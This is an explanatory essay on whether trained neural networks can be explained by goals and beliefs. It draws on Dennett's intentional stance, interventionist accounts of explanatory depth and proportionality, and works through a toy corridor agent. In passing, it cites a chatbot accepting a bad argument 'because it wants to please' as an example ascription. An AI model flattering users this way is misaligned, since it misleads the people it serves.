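# When trained neural networks may be explained by goals and beliefs: how far such explanations generalise, and the comparison with mathematical explanation in physics

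## What an intentional explanation of a trained network claims

An intentional explanation accounts for what a system does by citing its beliefs and goals. An everyday example is "She took the umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry." Philosophers use "intentional" to refer to the way a belief or desire is *about* something, such as rain, and not to mean "on purpose".

People also explain artificial neural networks by ascribing goals and beliefs to them. They say that a chess program gave up a bishop because it wanted to attack the king, or that a chatbot accepted a bad argument because it wants to please. This practice is disputed. One defence takes its standards from the philosophy of science. On this view, a good explanation holds in many different circumstances and identifies the features on which the behaviour depends, and some intentional explanations of networks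 do both. Judging this defence requires some idea of how networks come to behave as they do and what ascribing a goal to one commits us to.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Its inputs are numbers that represent pixels, words or the pieces on a board. The network combines these with another set of numbers, its weights, to produce numbers that represent a label, the next word or a move. The weights usually start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

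To train a network, a program runs it on an example and scores the output against a known right answer or by the reward it earned. For each weight, the program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the score, then shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, a very large number of times. Engineers choose the data, the scoring rule and the general layout of the network, but they do not write rules such as "castle when the king is exposed". If the trained network plays as though it followed that rule, someone has to discover this afterwards.

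Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers know every weight of a trained network exactly and can compute its output for any input, yet typically do not know how it performs its task. Ascribing goals to the network may give them some understanding of it without that knowledge.

### Dennett's three stances

The standard account of how such ascriptions work comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

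Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, that would mean tracing the input energy through the circuits until a move comes out. Dennett thought this would succeed in principle but would be pointless labour.

Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that each part does its job. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. That prediction is no longer reliable if the clock is filled with liquid helium, and predicting what it will do then requires physics.

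The *intentional stance* treats the object as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the object ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those wants as if those beliefs were true. In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. We can predict that it will go right without knowing anything about its brain or training. The predictor can't attribute beliefs arbitrarily. The working rule in *True Believers* is to attribute the truths that matter to the system's interests and that its experience has made available to it. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a trusted informant who lied.

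Each step up saves labour but requires a further assumption. Design-stance predictions fail if the machine breaks. Intentional predictions also fail if the machine works properly but is badly designed for its goals, because the predictor assumes it will pick the best available action. Dennett therefore recommended the intentional stance only where there is some reason to assume good design and the other two stances are impractical. If we found creatures on a distant planet, he argued, natural selection would give us that reason, because creatures that responded badly to common events in their environment would not have lasted.

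Trained networks fit this recommendation fairly well. The design stance is mostly unavailable because, unlike the chess programs of 1971, they have no designer's plan to consult. Training plays the part that natural selection plays for the creatures. But gradient descent fits the weights to the situations that came up in training, so success there is a much weaker reason to expect sensible behaviour in unfamiliar situations than in similar ones.

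### Prediction, explanation and literal truth

Suppose someone claims that a network wants to win at chess. The claim might help predict the network's next move, explain its last one, or be literally true, meaning that the network really has that desire. Much confusion comes from treating a claim that does one of these things as if it did all three.

An ascription of beliefs and desires deserves credit only for predictions that the observer could not have made just as well without it. Dennett noticed that he could perfectly predict the behaviour of the lectern in his lecture hall from the intentional stance. If the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it will stay put. This prediction is worthless because everyone already knew what the lectern would do, and Dennett had chosen the belief and the desire to fit.

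Someone can also predict everything a system does without being able to explain it. Dennett, developing an objection by Robert Nozick, imagined Martian physicists who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Dennett argued that they overlook the countless other ways he could have placed the order, and the fact that a different person could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. The outcome depends on what somebody believes or wants, and hardly at all on the finger movements. The people who run a neural network are in much the same position. They can compute every output without learning from the computation which features of the situation mattered.

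The remaining question is whether such explanations are literally true, and there are two main views. According to *interpretationism*, having beliefs is nothing more than being interpretable in the right way. *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025), as quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), says that a system has certain beliefs and desires "if and only if its actions are predicted sufficiently well" by supposing it to be rational and to have them. Dennett came to hold a similar view. In 1971 he declined to say that chess computers really have beliefs, because the predictions are the same whatever one calls the things ascribed. Ten years later he held that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if treating it as rational and ascribing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity. He still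 considered belief objective, because how well this strategy would work is a fact about the system, whether or not anyone adopts it.

The rival view is *representationalism*, which holds that a belief is a particular kind of state inside the believer. In *True Believers*, Dennett compares this to how people think about a virus, which a patient either has or doesn't have, and about which an outside observer can only make an educated guess. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept some version of representationalism. Even if a network behaves exactly as if it wanted to win, a representationalist will still ask what is going on inside it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) therefore examines both the internal representations of language models and their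 dispositions to act.

Some positions lie in between. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish pure interpretationism, for which being interpretable is enough, from a version that adds background conditions. One condition, which they attribute to Dennett, is that talk of beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Under this condition, thermometers don't count as believers, and whether a system does depends on comparing rival explanations. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, go further in the same direction and refer to explanation where the 2025 wording refers to prediction. On their formulation, the hypothesis of beliefs and desires must explain the behaviour well, which they take to mean that it is simpler than the alternatives and accurate across many circumstances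 that did not arise.

The dispute between the camps matters less to the defence of intentional explanation than one might expect. Smolin and Wilder point out that a sceptic could accept all of their evidence about predicting language models and still deny that it shows belief. Similarly, someone could grant that "it wants to win" is the best available explanation of a network's moves and still regard the wanting as a useful fiction. Others will find that position hard to maintain, since explanations are supposed to be true. Interpretationists avoid the problem by holding that the success of the ascription is what makes it true.

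### Two things called generalisation

Defenders of intentional explanations often say that such explanations "generalise", which is easy to misunderstand because people who work on neural networks already use the word for something else.

A *network's generalisation* is how the network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the word for the successful case, in which the network exploits regularities in its training data to solve a task on new data. An *explanation's reach* is the range of circumstances in which the explanation stays true. An explanation can have a long reach even when the network it describes generalises badly. For example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that networks trained on randomised data may memorise their examples and never learn to generalise. If one has done so, the explanation that it memorised the examples has a long reach,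 because it accounts for both the good score on training inputs and the failure on new ones. Conversely, a network can perform very well on new inputs even though an explanation of its behaviour in training is no longer true.

With intentional explanations, it is especially easy to confuse how well the network performs on new inputs with how well the explanation holds there. If an observer ascribes the goal the trainers intended, good performance on new inputs is also some evidence that the ascription still holds. If the observer ascribes a different goal, good performance may count against the ascription, and failing at the intended task in a competent, organised way may support it.

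Reach also comes in degrees. The design-stance explanation of the alarm clock is still a good one even though it fails in liquid helium. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a set of notes in the Stanford AI laboratory's archive filed under the initials of the computer scientist John McCarthy, applies this point to beliefs and desires. It argues that intentional concepts have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to reject them because nobody can say how they would apply in every conceivable state of the world. That seems right, and it means that a critic cannot dismiss an intentional explanation merely by finding a bizarre circumstance where it fails, but also that a defender has to say which circumstances it covers. Philosophers of science have a stricter notion for this purpose, invariance, which concerns whether a generalisation still holds when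 somebody deliberately changes one thing at a time.

### The argument in premises

The defence can now go into numbered steps. A *difference-maker* is a feature whose change would change the behaviour under explanation.

1. An explanation is a good one if it stays true across a wide range of circumstances and cites difference-makers.
2. Some intentional explanations of trained networks stay true across a wide range of circumstances and cite difference-makers.
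3. Therefore some intentional explanations of trained networks are good ones, and people are justified in giving them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Neither premise is about consciousness or the inner workings of the network, and a representationalist could accept the whole argument. The further claim that networks literally have beliefs and desires would require adding interpretationism, most naturally in Lederman and Mahowald's version.

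Premise 1 is a claim about explanation in general, and much depends on what counts as "wide". Premise 2 is an empirical claim about only some networks, which makes it easier to defend but limits its use. If one network has a good intentional explanation, we still need separate evidence before explaining another in the same way.

### An agent, a piece of cheese and nine cells

An invented case, small enough to check by hand, shows what that evidence could look like. A corridor has nine cells in a row. An agent stands in one cell and a piece of cheese lies in another, which gives 9 × 8 = 72 possible situations. A neural network controls the agent. It takes the positions of the agent and the cheese as input and outputs one step to the left or right. A step into an end wall leaves the agent where it was.

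During training the cheese is always in the right-hand end cell, and the network earns a reward when the agent reaches it. The agent can be in any of the other eight cells. Training therefore covers 8 situations out of 72, and after training the network steps right in all 8. Three explanations of this behaviour suggest themselves:

- *It wants the cheese.* Spelled out, the agent wants to reach the cheese, has correct information about where the cheese is, and steps towards it.
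- *It goes right.* The agent steps right wherever it stands. Neither the cheese nor any goal comes into it.
- *A table of the observed moves.* The table has eight rows, one for each position of the agent with the cheese in the end cell, and each row has the entry "right".

Of these, only "it wants the cheese" is an intentional explanation, but all three fit the eight training situations. Philosophers speak of underdetermination when several ascriptions of belief and goal fit the same evidence. A similar problem arises here between one such ascription and two simpler explanations. The cheese was also on the right for Dennett's mouse, so one run to the right would equally fit a mouse that always turns right. Nobody takes that possibility seriously, because people have seen mice in many other situations, whereas the network in the corridor has so far been seen only in the eight training situations.

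## Judging how far the explanation reaches across circumstances

All three explanations of the corridor fit the eight situations anyone has observed, but they differ over the other 64. "It wants the cheese" and "it goes right" both cover every position of the cheese, while the eight-row table covers only the situations it lists. If wider reach makes an explanation better, both are better than the table, but counting circumstances can't decide between them. Two philosophers of science, James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, have proposed a better measure.

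### Changing one thing and seeing what follows

Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, observe that most philosophers still gave laws of nature a central role in explanation. Their own account does without laws. The companion paper, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, gives the form of an explanation: some variables have certain values, a generalisation links those variables to an outcome, and the outcome follows. One of their examples is the height of a plant:

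height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are constants and U stands for unknown sources of error. The equation explains a plant's height because it lets people answer *what-if questions*, such as how tall the plant would have been with less water. It does so even though it isn't a law of nature and doesn't hold for some plants.

The answers have to be true of *interventions*. An intervention on the water changes the amount of water and affects the plant's height only through that amount. Watering with a high-pressure hose that damages the plant is not an intervention on the water, because the damage also affects the height. Controlled experiments are designed to approximate ideal interventions.

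A generalisation is *invariant* under an intervention if it still holds after somebody makes that change. To explain anything, it must hold under at least one *testing intervention*, meaning a change for which it predicts a different outcome. "It goes right" predicts a step to the right wherever the agent and the cheese are, so no change to their positions could be a testing intervention. Even if it is true in all 72 situations, it doesn't explain why the agent stepped right. Hitchcock and Woodward make the same point about the faint radiation left over from the big bang, which has a temperature of about three degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe. Anyone can derive the temperature of a particular region from that fact, but the fact doesn't show what the temperature depends on.

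A defender of "it goes right" could reply that the network would have gone left if the cheese had always been at the left-hand end in training. That may well be true, but it would explain the network's behaviour by the position of the cheese in training rather than by "it goes right".

Among explanations that meet the minimum, Hitchcock and Woodward call one *deeper* than another if its generalisation is more invariant. They list seven ways one generalisation can be better than another. It may be more accurate over the same range of changes, or hold over a wider range, as special relativity holds at speeds where Newton's laws fail. The actual case may lie well inside its range, and the range should also have no gaps. Hitchcock and Woodward describe an altered version of Galileo's law of falling bodies that gives the right answer for a few chosen heights and the wrong answer in between. They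 compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day, and deny that it is explanatory.

The way somebody brings a change about can also matter. The plant formula fails if all the water arrives on the last day of the growing season, so a formula with a separate variable for each week's water would be better. Explanations by belief often hold however the belief came about. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella whether she got the idea from the forecast, the clouds or a neighbour.

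The last two items on the list concern background conditions, and Hitchcock and Woodward treat them as nearly the same. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration, but it would give the wrong answer on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they still hold there. Hitchcock and Woodward think that making such a hidden dependence explicit is perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation.

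### Bob's anger

Hitchcock and Woodward begin their paper with explanations they consider shallow. The first is "Bob lashed out at Tom because he was angry." Anger is an emotion, not a belief or a goal, but this is an ordinary psychological explanation, and they expect every reader to find it shallow. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to defend intentional explanations by arguing that they are deep.

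The example is less of a problem than it first appears, because Hitchcock and Woodward say that shallow explanations are still explanations. Nor is the explanation shallow because it is psychological, since the same list includes a car that accelerated because Mary pressed the pedal and salt that dissolved because somebody put it in water. Each of these examples seems to answer only one what-if question. Hitchcock and Woodward make that complaint later in the paper against the philosopher David Lewis, for whom explaining an event means giving information about its causes. When we learn that one event caused another, we learn, roughly, that the second would not have happened without the first. We learn that Bob would not have lashed out if he had been calm, but not what he would have done if he had been mildly irritated, or if he had been angry and believed that Tom was armed.

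Attributing a goal often explains just as little. "It did that because it wanted to" answers one question at most. The cheese explanation does better only because, when spelled out, it combines a goal with correct information about the cheese's position, and together these determine the agent's step for every arrangement of agent and cheese. A defence based on depth therefore has to rest on how beliefs and goals together determine behaviour across many cases, rather than on the goal alone.

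Even a well-specified intentional explanation will be less deep than a good account of the mechanism. Hitchcock and Woodward expect a theory of plant physiology to explain growth more deeply than their formula, because the theory would still hold where the formula breaks down. Similarly, a full account of how the network computes its steps would still hold after somebody altered a few weights, whereas "it wants the cheese" might not. This is consistent with premise 1 of the defence, which requires a good explanation but not the deepest one. Galileo's law, for example, was still explanatory after Newton's arrived.

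### Two ways to deal with exceptions

Nearly every generalisation about behaviour has exceptions. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) distinguishes two ways of improving a generalisation that has exceptions.

The first is to find a generalisation with more *breadth*, meaning that it holds in more background circumstances. Suppose Mary has a gene that makes people take risks, and she went bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only for people who can afford it and live near a place that offers it. "The gene causes risk-taking" also holds for a carrier who drives recklessly instead.

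The alternative is to add *guidance*, meaning a statement of the circumstances in which the generalisation holds. High cholesterol causes heart disease only if it is low-density. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" covers exactly the same cases of disease as "high levels of cholesterol cause heart disease", but it shows people which patients to leave out.

Blanchard and colleagues argue that Hitchcock and Woodward's account counts guidance, but not breadth, as a merit in an explanation. If so, the account undervalues intentional explanations, whose main attraction is breadth. Citing what Dennett's stockbroker wanted shows that the purchase was more or less bound to happen, whatever the details of the day, which is what Blanchard and colleagues think breadth contributes.

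Claims about networks more often lack guidance about when they apply. A person who says that a chatbot wants to please its users rarely says in which conversations, or after what training. Adding the missing conditions usually improves the claim, but it can also stop the claim from explaining anything. Suppose the agent in the corridor always goes right, and somebody rescues the cheese explanation by adding "as long as the cheese is to its right". The amended explanation is correct in every situation it covers, but it predicts the same step in all of them. No testing intervention remains, so it no longer explains the agent's behaviour.

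### Competing with the full computation

Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, makes a more general objection to measuring an explanation's depth by its invariance. The fundamental laws of physics are the most invariant generalisations, so by this measure an explanation that uses them will always count as deeper than one from biology or psychology. Weslake thinks depth must depend on more than invariance.

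Weslake's main example, borrowed from Woodward, is a gas in a cylinder. When the piston is withdrawn, the gas expands at a constant temperature and its pressure settles at a new value. One explanation follows each of roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules through its collisions and adds up their impacts on the walls. Another uses the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure and volume to the amount of gas and its temperature. Woodward had argued that the molecular explanation leaves out the conditions under which the pressure would have been different. Weslake replies that the laws governing the molecules determine all of those conditions, even if nobody could do the calculation.

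Weslake thinks the molecular explanation lacks *abstraction*, the range of possible systems that fit the explanation as a whole. It includes the exact starting position of every molecule, so it fits a single type of system, whereas the gas-law explanation fits countless arrangements of molecules. Weslake doubts that anyone could measure abstraction on a scale, because the number of possible systems is usually infinite. But one explanation can still be ranked as more abstract than another if it fits every system the other fits and some that the other doesn't.

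The weights of a network correspond to the molecules here. Anyone who can compute the network's outputs from its weights can also compute what it would do if the weights were different. "It wants the cheese", if true, could also be true of a network with other weights or of a mouse. That makes it the more abstract explanation in Weslake's sense, and so in one respect the deeper one. Defenders of intentional explanation can appeal to this kind of depth, which Hitchcock and Woodward's account does not include and which Weslake means to add to their account, not to replace it. He also regards it as a contingent fact about the world that people can often gain abstraction without losing much invariance. Whether they can do so for a particular network is an empirical question.

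Buijsman (2022) applies these ideas to AI systems in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* ("XAI" means explainable AI). On his definition, an explanation of a system's output needs a generalisation that matches the system, within a chosen margin of error, on the actual input and on at least one other input that produces a different output. He considers an explanation better when its variables are more abstract, it covers more cases and it makes fewer errors.

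Buijsman tests the definition on an extreme case, a table that pairs every possible input with the system's exact output. The table is perfectly accurate and complete, but it explains very little. He attributes this to the variables, which may be as fine-grained as the colours of single pixels. One image classifier mistook a dragonfly on a yellow shovel for a banana, but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "The picture is mostly yellow" is a more helpful explanation than a list of yellow pixels, if it is true. How abstract the variables should be is a separate problem, which belongs with the question of whether an explanation names the right features.

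The table also has no use beyond the system it describes. Buijsman counts generality across systems as a virtue, but Hitchcock and Woodward hold that generality across different objects adds nothing to an explanation's depth. On their view, a neural circuit found in snails and humans has no deeper explanation than one found in a single species of snail, if the same interventions leave both generalisations intact. Buijsman's example is a classifier that used fingers to recognise a fish called the tench, because anglers were holding the fish in the training pictures. The explanation that the network learned an irrelevant feature that correlated with the right answer also applies to many other systems.

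The two positions differ less than they seem to, because retraining a network on different pictures is itself an intervention. The tench explanation predicts what would happen if the network were retrained without the fingers, so it would meet even the stricter standard. The observation that people and mice want things too predicts nothing about the network in the corridor, and the fact that it applies widely is no reason to accept the cheese explanation.

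Some evidence suggests that narrow explanations are also of little practical use. Buijsman describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a system that advised on insulin doses. People who saw two contrasting cases for each decision did no better than people who had no explanation. People who received a rule were better at identifying the factor that mattered, but no better at predicting the system's advice. The experimenters suspected that their rules were too narrow, because each applied to only one decision.

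### Two boxes joined by a wire

The case so far has been only that an intentional explanation can be broad and abstract if it is true. Dennett devised a thought experiment to show that anyone who refuses to give such explanations cannot grasp some regularities. The essay *Efficient parrots need "understanding"* retells it from his book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*.

A wire connects two black boxes. Box A has two buttons, and box B has a red light and a green one. One button always makes the red light flash, and the other always makes the green light flash. Scientists open the boxes and discover that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits along the wire. They can follow any string through the circuits, switch by switch, until a light comes on. They can also send strings of their own, but almost none of these turn on a light. They can't find anything that the strings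 that make the red light flash have in common.

The solution is that each box stores many true statements about the world and can derive others from them. The first button makes box A choose a statement it holds to be true, write it in English characters and pad the string with random bits. The other button makes it do the same with a falsehood. Box B translates the statement into its own language, checks it against its own store, and flashes red for true or green for false. Dennett concludes that observers who don't treat the strings as statements will never explain "the causal regularity".

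This regularity passes Hitchcock and Woodward's test easily. Replacing a true statement with a false one changes the light from red to green, while changing only the random bits at the end has no effect. The regularity also covers strings that nobody has ever sent. The scientists who trace circuits can predict all of those flashes too, but they lack a description that would still fit if somebody rebuilt the boxes with different circuits. Weslake calls this kind of generality abstraction.

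In the story, the two stores agree with each other and with the world, so what is true can't be distinguished from what the boxes believe. If an engineer edited box B's store to place Paris in Spain, a string that means "Paris is in Spain" should then produce a red flash. The rule "red for whatever box B believes" predicts this flash and "red for true statements" doesn't, so the explanation by belief holds in more circumstances. An observer would need to change the store to discover this.

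A larger worry is that Dennett decided what was inside the boxes, and nobody has done this for a trained network. The essay tries to fill this gap by comparing a model's size with the size of its training text. A small version of the language model Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, chiefly weights) and was trained on 15,000 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The essay concludes that the model could not have memorised all that text, so it must have found a meaningful way to compress it. This is a fair argument against treating the model as a lookup table, but a weaker one for attributing beliefs to it, because other kinds of rule also compress data, such as "it goes right", the shortest summary of the training data in the corridor.

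### A blob that heads for the wrong chute

In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) ask what could lead someone with no concept of a mind to reinvent the ideas of goals and beliefs.

The imaginary scientist understands only physics and studies a blob one centimetre across. In each trial a machine releases a ball down a rugged slope, and within five seconds the ball drops out of one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart. In over 90% of trials the blob has reached the spot under that chute within five seconds. The scientist knows the blob's top speed but not how the blob works.

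To predict which side of the midline the blob will be on after three seconds, she can reason backwards. The blob will be under the ball's chute by the fifth second, and its top speed limits how far it can travel in the last two seconds, so it must already be on that side by the third. This reasoning can also give numerical bounds. Suppose the ball is equally likely to go either way, 99% of releases set for the left chute reach it (and likewise for the right), and the blob finds the correct chute 90% of the time. Then the blob will go left in at least 78% of releases set for the left chute.

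The end point plays the part of a goal in this reasoning. She could try to work forwards from how the machine released the ball, but the slope is so rugged that the releases leading to the left chute form a list with no visible pattern. "The blob ends up where the ball falls" is far shorter than that list. If every ball went the way the machine launched it, she would not need to mention the end point.

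A second experiment introduces beliefs. The slope is inside a lead-lined box that hangs in a vacuum. Once the box is closed, the scientist switches on a magnetic field that diverts the ball from chute 1 to chute 2. No trace of the change can reach the blob, so it should head for chute 1, exactly as it would have without the field. To predict this mistake, the scientist has to consider where the ball would have fallen in the normal case, and that imagined case functions as a false belief.

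McGregor and Chrisley turn this into three sufficient conditions. They are that a system tends to bring about some outcome, that working back from the outcome is the most practical way to predict the system, and that some event could prevent the outcome without affecting what the system does in the meantime. When all three hold, the rational way to predict the system is to treat it as if it had a goal and a belief. McGregor and Chrisley deliberately take no position on whether it really has either.

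The argument supports premise 2 of the defence without presupposing anything mental. But "most practical" depends on who is making the prediction as well as on the system. A scientist who could immediately understand the blob's mechanism would not need its goals to predict its behaviour, and would need another reason, such as Weslake's, to mention them.

In the corridor example, the network receives the true position of the cheese in all 72 situations, so even a perfect record would support attributing a goal to the network, but not beliefs. To test whether belief adds anything to the explanation, an experimenter would have to put the cheese in cell 2 and give the network cell 9 as the cheese's position.

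### Scoring the corridor

The corridor is small enough to score each explanation in full. Three scores seem worth separating: *accuracy* is how often the predictions are correct, *power* is how much behaviour the explanation covers, and *complexity* is its length when fully written out. Researchers could use the same scores to compare whole families of explanations. If adding a little detail makes explanations by goals much more accurate, but adding the same amount to explanations by fixed rules improves their accuracy only slightly, that is a reason to call the behaviour goal-directed.

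The scores are less precise than they look. Length depends on vocabulary, so the cheese explanation would be longer in a language with no word for "towards". Accuracy is hard to judge when an agent is unskilled, because a beginner at chess may badly want to win and still choose few of the moves that a strong player with the same goal would.

The table shows how many situations each explanation covers and how many it would get right under two assumptions about what the agent does.

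| Explanation | Situations covered | Correct if the agent always heads for the cheese | Correct if the agent always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the cheese | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| It goes right | 72 | 36 | 72 |
| Table of the observed moves | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Swapping the agent and the cheese pairs each situation that has the cheese on the right with one that has it on the left, so there are 36 of each among the 72.

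If the agent always goes right, the cheese explanation is correct in half of the situations, the 36 where it predicts a step to the right, and wrong whenever it predicts a step to the left. It fails every testing intervention, so by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard it explains nothing. Its 36 correct predictions are lucky in the same way as the broken watch when it shows the right time.

We can't tell from the training data whether this is true, because all three explanations are perfectly accurate there. The table of moves has the least power and, at eight rows, is the longest. The other two are meant to apply equally widely, and "it goes right" is simpler because it doesn't mention the cheese. On this evidence, someone who relied on the three scores would have no reason to prefer the intentional explanation and a slight reason to reject it.

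"It wants the cheese" thus has a claimed reach of 72 situations and a tested reach of eight. More tests may not help. An experimenter could move the cheese around while keeping it somewhere to the agent's right, adding 28 situations and bringing the tested total to 36, but "it wants the cheese" and "it goes right" would both pass all of these tests. They predict different behaviour only when the cheese is on the agent's left, and researchers who test real networks in new environments try to create such situations. If the agent then steps left, "it goes right" is false and the cheese explanation has passed its first testing intervention, though 35 of the situations that could refute it are still untested.

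## Judging whether the explanation names the right features

Suppose the agent in the corridor steps left when the cheese is on its left. On one occasion, it steps left from cell 6 while the cheese is in cell 2. We might say it did so "because the cheese was in cell 2", "because the cheese was on its left" or "because of something in its surroundings". All three explanations may be true, but the second seems best, and a standard for judging explanations should show why.

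### A pigeon shown scarlet

Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with an example from Stephen Yablo. A trainer has taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck at red targets and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Because it was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since she would have pecked at a crimson target too.

Yablo calls this *proportionality*. A proportional cause includes what the effect depends on and leaves out the rest. According to *Proportionality* (2021), a philosophy blog post, Yablo also made the stronger claim that in this case the statement about red is true and the one about scarlet is false. Woodward's version needs only the weaker claim that one explanation is better. He asks that an explanation give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and only that information, without distinguishing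 between states of the cause that lead to the same effect.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, applies the two conditions to the pigeon, Sophie. If "scarlet" means scarlet as opposed to every other colour, the explanation wrongly implies that Sophie would have ignored a crimson target, so it fails (a). A list of every shade with her response to it would be accurate, but it would separate crimson from scarlet although she treats them alike, so it fails (b). An explanation that cites "red as opposed to any other colour" passes both.

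The same reasoning picks out the middle answer in the corridor. "The cheese was in cell 2", taken as a contrast with every other cell, implies that the agent would have gone right if the cheese had been in cell 3. In fact it would have gone left for any cell from 1 to 5 and right for 7, 8 or 9, so the side the cheese was on made the difference. Condition (b) also helps to explain why Buijsman's complete table of inputs and outputs explains so little, since most of its rows differ in ways that don't affect the output.

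### Which variables may enter the contest

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, agrees that "red" is the better explanation but denies that Woodward's account can show this. On his account, almost anything with at least two possible states can be a cause, so whether an explanation counts as good depends on which states someone chooses to compare. She looks for choices that satisfy the account's rules but still give bad explanations.

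One such choice contrasts scarlet with cyan and includes no other colours. Sophie pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so each state of the cause has a different effect. Both of Woodward's conditions hold, and proportionality gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet".

Requiring *exhaustivity*, which means covering the whole range of circumstances in which the pigeon would or wouldn't peck, solves this problem but favours lists of alternative causes. "Red" is now better than the contrast of scarlet with cyan, because it also covers crimson and green. But other things would probably make a real pigeon peck, such as food, a tickle on the chin or an electric current in the cerebellum. "She saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, or received a current" is then more exhaustive than "red", and so better by this standard. Franklin-Hall gives a parallel case from ecology. People explain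 a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes. By the standard of exhaustivity, they should instead cite "foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake", which is a bad explanation of what happened to these rabbits.

She also considers adding a preference for stability, meaning that a causal relation should depend on few background conditions. Pecking at red requires light, and pecking at food may require moving air to carry the smell. The long list requires all such conditions together, so "red" is more stable. But someone can write the conditions into the list, as in "she saw red in good light with a working visual system, or smelled food in moving air, or...". No scientist would use this variable, yet it leaves no background conditions and fully satisfies proportionality, exhaustivity and stability.

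Franklin-Hall ends by considering two solutions, and doubts both. The first is to restrict explanations to "natural" properties, but Woodward wants to avoid that kind of metaphysics, and philosophers would probably copy their list of natural properties from the sciences anyway. The second, which follows John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can manipulate. We can change what a person does much more easily by talking to her than by adjusting her neurons, so this would favour psychological explanations. Franklin-Hall objects that the best explanation would then depend on the tools available at the time. Campbell's proposal would also give less support to intentional explanations of networks than to those of people, because an engineer can change a network's weights directly.

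### Blanchard's reply

Blanchard starts from Woodward's view that the purpose of explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red as opposed to other colours" includes everything that "scarlet as opposed to cyan" does, because turning the target cyan is one way of making it a colour other than red. It also covers changing the target to every other colour that isn't red.

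The long list lacks some of the information that "red" gives. It implies that Sophie wouldn't have pecked if the red, the food, the tickling and the current had all been absent. But it doesn't imply that changing the target's colour alone would have stopped her, because it leaves open whether somebody was also tickling her.

Blanchard traces this to a difference between the two cases. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, but a pigeon can see red while someone tickles it. He therefore counts exhaustivity as a merit only where the added circumstances exclude those already covered, as one colour excludes another. This removes the reason for preferring the long list but doesn't yet favour "red", so he adds a principle of *specificity*: an explanation is worse if it lumps the actual cause together with separate factors that made no difference on this occasion. The long list suggests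 that preventing a tickle might have prevented the peck, even though nobody was tickling the pigeon.

The reply works for the pigeon example. Whether two circumstances could occur together is a matter of logic, so Blanchard needs neither natural properties nor facts about what people can currently manipulate. Specificity also counts against Franklin-Hall's enormous variable, which combines separate factors in the same way. The reply is weakest in its use of the word "suggests", because the long list never asserts that a tickle caused the peck, and a critic could say that an explanation is not defective just because hearers might draw a wrong inference from it. Blanchard also reports that Woodward has dropped condition (b) and no longer ranks "red" above a complete and accurate list of shades, though Blanchard is not convinced that Woodward was right to drop it.

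The reply counts against vague intentional explanations. Saying "The chatbot accepted the argument because it wanted to please, or to end the conversation, or because it believed the argument" is worse than naming whichever of these was responsible. But Blanchard defends this only for explanations of single events. He thinks a list of every possible cause would answer the general question of why pigeons peck perfectly well. People often make general claims about networks, such as "it wants to please", and his defence does not cover those.

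A larger gap is that proportionality only compares more and less detailed descriptions of the same cause. Franklin-Hall sets aside explanations that open up the mechanism between cause and effect, because nobody disputes that Woodward's account ranks those higher. So proportionality can favour "the cheese was on its left" over "the cheese was in cell 2", but it can't favour either of them over a full account of the network's computation. Weslake's appeal to abstraction was meant for that comparison. *Autonomy generalised* develops another idea, from Woodward's later work, that low-level details may matter in general but stop mattering once the higher-level facts are settled. In the corridor, someone who already knows which side the cheese is on gains nothing by learning its exact cell. If the same were true of the network's weights once its goal and beliefs were settled, that would be a good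 reason to leave the weights out of the explanation.

### A wolf in the snow

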